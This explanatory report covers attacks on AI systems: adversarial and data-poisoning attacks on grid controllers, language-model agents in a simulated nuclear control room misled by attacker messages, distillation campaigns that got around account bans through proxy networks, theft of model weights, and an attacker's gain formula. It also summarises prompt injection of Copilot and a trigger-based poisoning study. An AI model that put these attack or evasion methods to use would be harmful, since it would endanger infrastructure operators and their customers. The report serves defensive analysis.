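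AI that sets controls has the fewest safeguards between it and the equipment. In some experimental systems, an AI agent chooses a controller's parameters, such as how strongly it reacts to a change. *Stable but Unsafe* (2026) points out that an attacker who alters these parameters doesn't need to falsify any sensor reading or command. The process can remain mathematically stable, and so pass a common test, while still swinging dangerously far before it settles. Attackers could also interfere earlier, when the controller is being designed. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) analyses how false measurements can lead engineers to build a controller that makes the process unstable.

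### False readings over successive decisions

A single wrong output often does little harm, because the next reading can correct it. An attacker who can keep interfering may do better by planning several steps ahead. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) describes a way to calculate such a plan. The paper models the target as a machine that moves between a few states, and gives the attacker some chance of controlling each move.

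Choi and her co-authors give the example of a self-driving car that an attacker wants to stop. If the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of making the car slow down and then a 10 per cent chance of making it stop, the chance of both is 9 per cent. If the attacker instead has a 50 per cent chance of making it start to park and then a 50 per cent chance of making it stop, the chance of both is 25 per cent. The second plan is more likely to work, even though its first step is harder. The authors describe the paper as work in progress, and they have not measured the method's effect on a plant or in a simulator.

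Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, measured the effect of repeated interference. They used a standard simulated grid with 123 buses (connection points) and added 20 solar installations. Every hour, a controller sets the solar inverters, batteries and other equipment that affect voltage. It is trained to keep every voltage within 5 per cent of its normal value, while wasting little power and switching equipment as seldom as possible.

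The controller picks the action with the highest estimated value, Q. During training, it adjusts its estimates towards

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Here s is the current state of the grid, a is the action, r is the immediate reward, and s′ and a′ are the state and action an hour later. The factor γ is 0.995, so the last hour of the day counts almost as much as the current one.

The attacker knows the whole model but can alter only the voltage readings, each by at most 10% of normal voltage. Every hour, the attacker looks for false readings that push the controller towards the action with the lowest Q-value. Because the Q-value includes later hours, the attack can favour actions whose harm comes later.

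The effects of a bad decision can outlast the false reading that caused it, because the state also includes the charge left in the batteries and the previous settings of the other equipment. If false readings make the controller discharge a battery at a fifth of its capacity per hour, the battery loses 60 per cent of its capacity in three hours. It may then be empty during the evening peak, even if every reading is correct by then. Wrong settings on other equipment also persist until the controller changes them, and its training discourages frequent changes.

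Chung and Zhang ran each test for 50 simulated days and counted how often a voltage left the permitted range. They used two gradient methods that also work on images, one with a single step and the other with 20 smaller steps.

| Controller's training | Violations without attack | Single-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| With single-step attacks | Not reported | 0 | 257 |
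| With 20-step attacks | Not reported | 0 | 0 |

For the ordinary controller, the 20-step attack increased violations from about one every two hours to between four and five an hour. It did more harm than the single-step attack even though it altered 44 per cent of readings by the maximum amount, compared with 92 per cent for the single-step attack. The study measures the total effect of repeated interference but doesn't separate the immediate harm of each false reading from the harm carried over from earlier hours.

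Adversarial training worked very well here. Even without an attack, the adversarially trained controllers scored slightly better than the ordinary one, whereas the same training often makes image detectors worse on ordinary pictures. However, the test attacks were no stronger than those used in training, and the ordinary controller was a weak baseline that allowed 650 violations even when not under attack.

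The attacker had large advantages too. A change of 0.1 is as wide as the permitted voltage range, so a voltage near the bottom of the range could appear to be above the top. The simulated attacker did not have to get past an operator or a check for implausible readings. Chung and Zhang did not give the same false readings to a conventional controller, which might have made mistakes as well. Their results show that this AI controller was vulnerable, but not that replacing a conventional controller with AI makes a grid easier to attack.

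### Choosing the moment

An attacker may not need to interfere constantly. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested an AI assistant that recommends ways to relieve overloaded power lines. The assistant made a decision every five minutes on a simulated 14-bus grid.

One attacker altered the measurements at every step by up to 10 per cent, a change that earlier research had found too small for a standard consistency check to detect. This changed fewer than two decisions in 1,000, and the grid still ran for more than 90 per cent of its usual time before failing. Another attacker was trained to choose when and how to interfere. It changed 53 decisions in 1,000 and cut the running time to less than 30 per cent of normal.

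Unlike the random measurement faults, the trained attacker could choose its timing and also replace some measurements with zero or a very large number. Its choice of moment and target probably still mattered a good deal, because the random faults changed as many as 27 decisions in 1,000 while the grid kept more than 90 per cent of its running time.

The errors did not always build up. In one run with the trained attacker, the grid returned to its normal state about 100 minutes after a large disturbance but took around 17 hours to recover from a smaller one. The simulation carried out every recommendation, whereas the system is intended to be used with a human dispatcher who can reject a recommendation or ask for an explanation.

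### Weather data and recovery from a blackout

An attacker who can't reach a plant's own sensors may be able to tamper with its demand forecasts, because these often use weather data from outside companies. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) studies what happens if operators rely on tampered forecasts after a blackout.

The researchers divided a modified version of the same 123-bus grid into four *microgrids*, sections that can run on their own local power. Operators reconnect each microgrid in stages and must match supply to demand at every stage. A model forecasts demand from the previous 72 hours of data, and another program uses the forecast to plan the stages. The simulated attacker could query the forecasting model and alter a few of its weather inputs. The researchers then checked whether the resulting plan would work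 with the real demand.

Altering four weather values made the plan for one microgrid fail at its second stage, leaving 81 per cent of its demand without power. Altering six values left 22 per cent of demand unsupplied in a second microgrid, and altering eight left about 1 per cent unsupplied in a third. The fourth microgrid recovered fully. A less selective attack altered 72 values but failed to disrupt one of the microgrids that the targeted attack had disrupted.

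The worst failure came from a forecast that was off by only 0.8 per cent. In that run, which had eight altered values, the plan for the second stage assumed a demand of 2,822 kilowatts, but actual demand was 2,844. An error of almost the same size had done no harm at the first stage, when the local power sources still had room to adjust. At the second stage, a limit on how quickly they could change their output left too little room.

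Ordinary forecasts are often wrong by more than 0.8 per cent, so a plan this tight could easily fail without an attacker. The study avoids this problem by assuming the forecasting model is accurate when nobody tampers with it. It also counts a stage as failed when the plan breaks a technical limit, though real operators might be able to disconnect a few customers and continue. The researchers recommend keeping more generating capacity in reserve for the later stages, which would protect against ordinary forecasting errors as well as attacks.

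Unlike the attacker in the voltage experiment, this one did not have to supply new false data every hour. Operators would base several later steps on the same forecast and might not discover the error until they reconnected customers.

### The principles of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published CISA's guidance on AI in OT. It is voluntary and has four principles:

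1. **Understand AI.** Staff should know how AI can fail and be able to check its outputs by other means, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.
2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Operators should ask whether an established technology would do the job. Suppliers should disclose any AI built into their equipment and let the operator switch it off.
3. **Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.** Operators should assign responsibility for each AI system, audit it regularly and test it away from the live plant first.
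4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** Operators should monitor AI systems, keep people involved in critical decisions and plan for the AI to fail.

The guidance states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they are unreliable and can invent facts. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also supports this advice. In its experiment, teams of five language-model agents ran a simulated nuclear control room while an attacker sent them misleading messages. With a fixed set of attacks, between 8.7 and 12.1 per cent of sessions ended with the loss of a critical safety function, depending on the model. In a larger test where the attacker adapted to the team's responses, the rates for two of the models were 24 and 38 per cent.

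The simulator described the plant in text and did not model reactor physics, so these rates do not measure the danger to a real reactor. But the results suggest that a second language model is a poor substitute for a fixed safety limit. In one configuration, adding an AI safety adviser cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 21 to 1 per cent for a team using one model, but raised it from 33 to 43 per cent for a team using another.

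To keep AI systems from becoming a way into the plant, CISA recommends that the plant push data out to them, through a one-way connection if possible, without giving them permanent access. An intruder who took over a forecasting system then couldn't use it to send commands to a pump. This arrangement suits forecasting and fault prediction, where a person can act on the result, but not a controller like Chung and Zhang's, which has to send settings back. It also doesn't prevent an attacker from falsifying the data before it leaves the plant, or from giving the operator bad advice.

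The guidance advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a *human in the loop*, a person who takes part in the decision. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. As with an office assistant's summaries, a person's approval helps only if they can check the facts independently, for example with a separate sensor.

If the AI fails, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before they switch. Manual operation takes practice, and CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skill. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more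 than 48 hours.

### Attacks on real plants

A 2018 cyberattack on a major US provider of load forecasts is the closest known case to an attack on AI in a plant. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) mentions it briefly but does not report that the attackers changed any forecasts.

Attacks on ordinary control systems are well documented. *PLCBench* (2026) cites the malware Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges; BlackEnergy, which was linked to attacks on Ukrainian power companies; and Triton, which targeted an industrial safety system. In November 2023, a group linked to Iran compromised a controller that regulated water pressure at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. According to *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025), the attack forced the operators to switch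 to manual control.

US utilities suffered another wave of attacks in 2026. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes AI as a tool for the attackers, not their target. *America's Water Systems Are Still Too Exposed to Cyberattack* (Lasky, 2026) argues that the attacks on water systems reveal a deeper problem than vulnerable programmable logic controllers, because technology, regulation and resources have all failed to close the security gap.

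These cases show that some attackers are willing to interfere with physical processes and able to reach the equipment. Triton also shows that they may target the safety system, so a plant can't assume that this system will always prevent harm from a bad AI decision. But the cases provide little evidence about how vulnerable AI is. An attacker who already controls a PLC can often change the process directly, without misleading a model. AI gives attackers a new opportunity mainly when they can't reach the controllers but can reach something the AI depends on, such as a weather service.

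The lack of confirmed attacks on AI may mean that few plants let it control anything important, or that attackers have easier options. Some attacks could also have gone unrecognised, because a tampered forecast can look like an ordinary bad one. CISA recommends recording the inputs and outputs of every AI component, which could help investigators tell the two apart.

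## Copying and stealing frontier models

A *frontier model*, one of the most capable of its time, costs a great deal to develop. A competitor or a foreign state can try to get one for less money, either by sending it prompts through its normal interface and training another model on the answers, or by breaking in and copying its weights. US companies and agencies have accused Chinese firms of using the first method on a very large scale. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a leading company's weights, but security reviews reported in December 2026 suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic could not reliably prevent such a theft.

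### How distillation works

Developers often use distillation to make a smaller, cheaper version of their own model. Engineers call the original the teacher and the new model the student. At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), and the student gives it a probability q(v). Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ p(v) log q(v),

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the teacher gives "pneumonia" 70 per cent and "bronchitis" 25 per cent, the student also learns that bronchitis was plausible.

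A rival usually sees only the text a model produces, not the probabilities the model gave to each possible token. It has to train its student model as if each token that appeared had a probability of 1, so it needs more answers to learn the same thing. Written-out reasoning is especially useful because each token gives the student another prediction to learn from. The answer to a maths problem may be only one or two tokens long, but a worked solution may have 2,000.

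Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese firms got around this through proxy services, which resell access using networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could also reach.

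Anthropic could identify the campaigns by their repeated prompts. One prompt, for example, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. A single request like this is unremarkable, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

DeepSeek gave Claude finished responses and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have produced them. This reasoning may not match how the responses were actually produced, but a student model can still learn from it. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the student can benefit from Claude's judgement without imitating Claude's text.

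### What a copy lacks

A student model learns mainly what the copier asked about, so someone who collects only programming answers should not expect it to give better medical advice. The copier also needs a capable model to start with and the chips to train it. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of a 15-trillion-token training set. That is a lot for fine-tuning, but far too little to replace the earlier training that gives a model its general knowledge.

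The teacher's refusals may not carry over either. Anthropic warns that models illicitly distilled from Claude are unlikely to keep its safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. Training examples that contain no refusals do not teach the student to refuse, though the copier can add safeguards later. Claude would have refused to give the most dangerous answers, so the danger comes mostly from general abilities, such as programming, that the student could apply to a harmful task.

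A distilled model can also help someone attack the original, because a model trained to imitate Claude may be a better stand-in for Claude when preparing attacks than an unrelated model. None of the published accusations describes anyone using a distilled model this way.

### The accusations of 2026

The three firms in Anthropic's February disclosure were DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

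Anthropic attributed the campaigns with high confidence. It matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, traced DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and, in some cases, compared findings with other companies. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders largely have to trust its attribution. OpenAI also complained that month to a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to the law and security journal Just Security.

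The White House took up the accusation in April. In a memo reported by Axios in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that copying could remove guardrails meant to keep a model's output "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Anthropic had described a case that fits this concern, in which DeepSeek used Claude to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways censors would accept, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

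According to the security association ASIS, Kratsios also wrote that copied models could appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This implies that they may be worse at tasks the benchmarks leave out. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a State Department cable then named the same three firms that Anthropic had.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI issued an advisory, AA26-251A, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. The agencies also described requests that automatically switched to another route when a company blocked the first, and teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

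Two days later, Anthropic reported seven campaigns it had detected since February. In the largest, operators affiliated with Alibaba conducted 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That is more than nine times the total for all three firms in February.

Some of this activity also harmed the firms' own users. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed users' conversations with their models into Claude and trained on the replies. The conversations included sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and state-affiliated users. Other firms bought transcripts from proxy services that had saved customers' conversations without telling them. A firm that buys transcripts doesn't need to use Claude itself, so monitoring its accounts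 would not reveal the purchase.

### How much did the copying matter?

The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone cannot show how much a model gained, which someone could measure only by training it with and without the copied answers. Anthropic claimed more cautiously that the companies' progress depended "in significant part" on American models.

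The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the copied data. But if DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude averaged 2,000 tokens each, and it paid $15 per million tokens, they cost $4,500. Even a hundred times as many would have cost $450,000. The published figure is therefore misleading mainly if it should include what Anthropic and others spent developing the abilities that DeepSeek copied.

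The dates in the section on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list models that they say the company copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, but R1 had already appeared in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the stated period would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without an account. These errors and oddities are a reason not to treat every entry as established, though they do not undermine the whole advisory.

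The agencies add that the Chinese government was likely aware of the copying. That is a weaker accusation than saying the government directed it, and a headline such as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) blurs the difference. The evidence of military interest in the method is stronger. The Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, found Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 on distilling the reasoning of leading models. Some described ways to evade detection, and much of that work came from researchers affiliated with the Chinese military, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

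Distillation also complicates US limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic, which supports those limits, argues that copying at scale requires advanced chips. Training the student model does require them, but the teacher model runs on chips in data centres belonging to the US company or its partners, so a firm with few chips can benefit from someone else's. A lack of chips can still hold a firm back. Lawfare cites a Chinese blogger's report that DeepSeek V4 handles only text because the company lacked computing power and cash. It also cites DeepSeek's own estimate that V4 trails the leading models by about three to six months.

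### Theft, breach of contract or competition

None of the three firms accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. People could reasonably disagree about whether to call the copying theft. The teacher model's owner still has the model, and nobody has taken a file from its servers. Firms in other industries buy rivals' products to learn from them, and Anthropic itself says that in other circumstances distillation is "a widely used and legitimate training method".

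The case for breach of contract is clearer. Customers accept terms when they open an account, and the agencies accuse the Chinese firms of violating them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the alleged copying as illegal, but breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime. Stealing a credit card or an access key to open or use an account is a crime, whatever the person then asks the model. If Anthropic is right that proxy services did this, the services committed fraud even if training on the answers was lawful.

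The companies making the complaint also trained their models on other people's work. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's accusation with Anthropic's agreement in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, after they accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries. The comparison is partly fair. In both cases, the strongest part of the complaint is about how the material was obtained, and the harder question is whether a developer may train on it at all.

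The advisory also groups together different kinds of conduct. For example, MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code to write and check its own internal software. This may have broken Anthropic's access rules, but it does not copy the model, and most Claude Code customers also use the tool to write code.

### Making copying harder

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies look for suspicious prompts and patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. They also want model developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare records, since a campaign spread across several of them may look small to each one. Anthropic had already begun sharing technical indicators and had tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which proxy services often exploited.

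The agencies' most unusual recommendation is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers, so that models trained on those answers learn less. This would amount to poisoning the copier's training data. A copier can test the answers for tampering, and the agencies report that Chinese firms already do.

Giving suspected copiers worse answers could also harm honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 22,800 copiers and 99,800 honest customers. Four in five of the people receiving worse answers would therefore be honest customers, and they would find a subtle change hard to notice. The company could reduce the harm by altering answers only when several signs point to the same network.

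Better checks on new accounts avoid that problem, but people can get around them. ASIS reports that, according to a House committee report, Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad even after US companies tightened their controls.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities that a copier would never have thought to ask about.

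| | Distillation | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Accounts or transcripts, and a model and chips of its own | A way into the developer's systems or the help of an insider, and chips to run the model |
| What the attacker gets | An imitation, best on the subjects the attacker asked about | The model as it was on the day of the theft |
| The model's refusals | Often missing unless the copier adds them | Present, but the thief can train them away |
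| What the owner can do later | Close accounts to stop further copying | Very little |
| Use against systems running the original | Attacks may transfer | The thief can test attacks on the same weights |

Someone who steals a model's weights does not get later versions of the model, and may not get its training data or the separate filters that surround it. But Anthropic could not ban users of a stolen copy of Claude or see what they asked it. An intruder who can also overwrite the weights could sabotage the model.

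The thief could also use the stolen copy to prepare attacks on the model's users without being seen. For example, the thief could test thousands of versions of a referral letter on the copy and send the hospital only the one that worked best. That letter might still fail, because the hospital had adapted its version of the model with its own cases and added fixed rules.

Because model files are large, developers can slow their theft by limiting the rate at which data leaves the network. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte. Over a connection carrying a gigabit a second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. A limit of one megabyte a second would stretch that to more than 11 days, giving the security team more time to notice. Storing the weights at half the precision would halve the copying time, and the limit does not stop an insider who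 can carry away a disk.

Developers also have to consider theft by people who already have access. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, Axios reports. The case did not involve a finished model's weights.

### RAND's five security levels

The US research organisation RAND (2024) published the most widely used scale for rating how well developers protect model weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop, with a rough estimate of that attacker's resources.

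| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional who takes an easy opportunity | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency in a standard operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
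| 5 | One of the most capable states, with the theft as a top priority | 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

The steps between levels are very uneven, and the attacker's budget grows a thousandfold from level 3 to level 5. States may also have resources that money cannot quickly buy, such as agents inside a supplier or a stock of unknown software flaws. A company at level 3 may therefore be well protected against criminals but have little chance against a determined intelligence agency.

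The levels cover physical and human routes as well as hacking, and a developer is only as secure as its least protected route. Strong encryption on the main servers would not help much if an engineer could copy the weights to a laptop.

### The assessments of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully" at that level, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not independently verify the report.

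*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic below level 3, a slightly stronger claim than "at or just below". The difference matters more for stopping criminals and insiders, whom level 3 should stop, than for stopping states, which requires more than level 3.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise score, because an outside assessor could miss a protection that the company keeps secret. The assessor could equally miss a weakness.

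The objection does little to answer the main concern, which Anthropic had already conceded in a risk report in August. The company wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or better. It put sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown chains of software flaws outside the scope of its protections. It added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to do so. Excluding sophisticated insiders may also help explain a score just below level 3, since RAND includes insiders at that level.

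For OpenAI, the public case rests more on the anonymous sources and on Rosen. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that in September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with Claude's help. A team that small has far fewer resources than the criminal syndicates at level 3. But the break-in does not show that the researchers could have stolen a model, because breaking into a company does not necessarily give access to its model weights.

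Constantin reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) that both companies have been hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. Former intelligence officers may help most in countering the recruitment of insiders and other methods that ordinary security engineers rarely face. Stronger protection would also mean keeping the weights on fewer machines and giving fewer people access to them, which is difficult for companies whose researchers work on the models every day and whose customers use them through many data centres. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about the dangers of AI. She thinks they could do much more and that the government should require it.

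## How the spread of AI changes what attackers gain

In the most damaging incidents so far, criminals stole data through weaknesses in the ordinary software around a model. Most of the successful attacks that misled a model were researchers' experiments.

| Target | Access needed | Who did it | Harm shown | Where the weakness lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign recognition in four commercial cars | Stickers on a sign | Researchers | One car missed stop signs | In the model |
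| Recognition of Russian bombers | Control of the aircraft | A state | None measured | Possibly in the model |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email or a link | Researchers | Data leaks in demonstrations | Both |
| Cylance's antivirus model | A copy of the product | Researchers | Known malware passed as harmless | Mostly in the model |
| AI malware analysts (Gaslight) | Text in the attacker's own file | A group aligned with North Korea | None shown | In the model |
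| Language models in training (250 documents) | Some of the training text | Researchers | Gibberish after a trigger | In the model |
| Chatbots (Pravda network) | Public websites | Pro-Kremlin operators, state control unproven | Some answers cited the sites or repeated false claims | Both |
| Drift's customers | A break-in at the supplier | Criminals | Data theft from hundreds of companies | Around the model |
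| LiteLLM's users | Stolen or leaked credentials | Criminals | Theft of keys and passwords | Around the model |
| Simulated voltage control | The model and its sensor readings | Researchers | Voltages outside their limits | In the model |
| Claude (distillation) | Fraudulent accounts | Chinese companies, according to Anthropic | Rivals trained on its answers | Around the model |

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers 602 organisations that had suffered breaches, about a fifth of which reported an attack on their AI models or applications. A year earlier the figure was 13 per cent, according to IBM's *13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications* (2025). Frequent causes in 2026 were badly configured cloud services and compromised connections between programs, and 92 per cent of the organisations whose AI was attacked lacked proper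 AI access controls. The sample excludes organisations without a breach, so the share among all organisations must be lower.

Attackers could still gain from the spread of AI because they get more entry points, companies let AI do more on its own, many AI systems share the same components, and fewer people may be able to take over when the AI fails.

### More entry points

Each AI system that reads email, web pages or customers' messages gives outsiders another place to put text. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 25.0 per cent a year later, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau reworded its question in October 2026, but the share had already reached 24.6 per cent by then. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the same survey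 that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI.

Other estimates are much higher. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the Census figures with those of Ramp, which handles business spending, and the consultancy McKinsey. In September 2026, 55.9 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI, while nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation used it regularly. Over a third of those respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so the survey provides little information about small firms. The Census survey is the best guide to US businesses as a whole, but it counts every business equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the same survey by employment, which raises the share for the winter of 2025–26 from 18 to 32 per cent.

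These figures count each company once, whether it uses a chatbot to write advertisements or has 50 agents connected to its databases, so they don't measure the number of entry points. Among the firms that used AI that winter, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions. Managers may also not know about all the AI in use, since Microsoft reports that nearly one in three employees use AI agents their employer has not approved.

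Attackers are already looking for exposed systems. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 80,469 sessions in eleven days from two internet addresses probing for access to more than 73 models. According to *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, the scans began on 28 December 2025 and looked for misconfigured servers that would let an outsider use commercial models. The article's title is too strong, because Skynet, malware written to mislead AI analysts, had appeared six months earlier. The scans show interest in free access to models, but not that anyone got in.

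### More authority

An AI system's value to an attacker depends on what the system is allowed to do. An attacker who controls an assistant that can pay invoices, for example, can steal money directly.

Over 80 per cent of the 500 largest US companies use active AI agents, according to Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026). Microsoft based its report on a survey of security managers and data from its own tools for building agents. The figure does not show how many agents each company has or whether they can do anything consequential.

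IBM reports that AI agents' accounts often have elevated privileges, but fewer than half of the organisations it studied actively secure such non-human accounts. Only 40 per cent reported using access controls on AI models and data.

A coding assistant can be particularly useful to an attacker because it works on a computer that holds source code and often passwords. In July 2025, someone put malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the US policy group ARI, says the instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. The 964,000 figure is an upper limit on the number of possible victims, since many users may not have installed that version.

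### Shared suppliers

Many companies buy AI from the same few suppliers. In April 2026, 34.4 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports that only 50.6 per cent paid for any AI, so at least 16.1 per cent must have paid both.

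Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, found an overlap of 16 per cent between Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers in Ramp's earlier data, up from 8 per cent a year before. If the overlap was still about that size in April, nearly every business that paid for AI paid Anthropic or OpenAI. A company that pays both may still have no backup for either, because, as Kharazian suggests, its engineers may prefer one model while its sales team uses another.

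The suppliers in turn depend on a small number of cloud companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined 61 per cent covers all cloud computing, not just AI. It also overstates how much can fail at once, because each company runs many data centres and a fire would affect only one. However, an attacker with a stolen administrator's password may gain access to many of them.

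### People who can take over

There is only weak evidence that AI has already reduced people's capacity to take over from it. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 95.7 per cent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and only 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment over three years.

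Staff numbers do not show whether people still practise the work or check the AI's output carefully. ARI cites a review of 74 studies in health care, aviation and the military, which found that people oversee a decision less well once an automated system has proposed an answer. The review dates from 2012 and covers older systems, but there is no obvious reason why a fluent language model would make people more careful. In the survey of industrial operators, only 15 per cent could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, though the survey doesn't show that AI caused this lack of capacity.

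### The attacker's sum

An attacker who wants money can estimate the expected gain from an attack as

gain = N × p × v − C.

An attacker's expected gain is Npv − C, where N is the number of systems the attacker can reach, p is the chance of success on each, v is the value of each success, and C is the cost of the attack. Suppose an attack costs $500,000 to prepare and has a 20 per cent chance of success on each system, and each compromised system is worth $10,000. Each reachable system then adds $2,000 to the expected gain, so the attacker can expect a profit if more than 250 systems are reachable. With 1,000 systems, the expected gain is $1.5 million.

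Shared components raise N without raising the cost much. Giving AI systems more authority raises v, and so does a lack of people who can take over from them, because a hospital that can't work without its assistant may pay a larger ransom. If the value of each system doubles to $20,000, the attacker needs 125 of them. If the value stays at $10,000 but defenders halve the chance of success to 10 per cent, the attacker needs 500.

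The formula leaves out the cost of attacking each additional system. Many attackers have to sort stolen files, test passwords or negotiate with each victim. If that work costs an average of $1,000 per system in the example, the threshold rises from 250 systems to 500. At $2,000, the attack never pays, however many systems share the flaw. This may be one reason criminals who steal thousands of credentials use only some of them.

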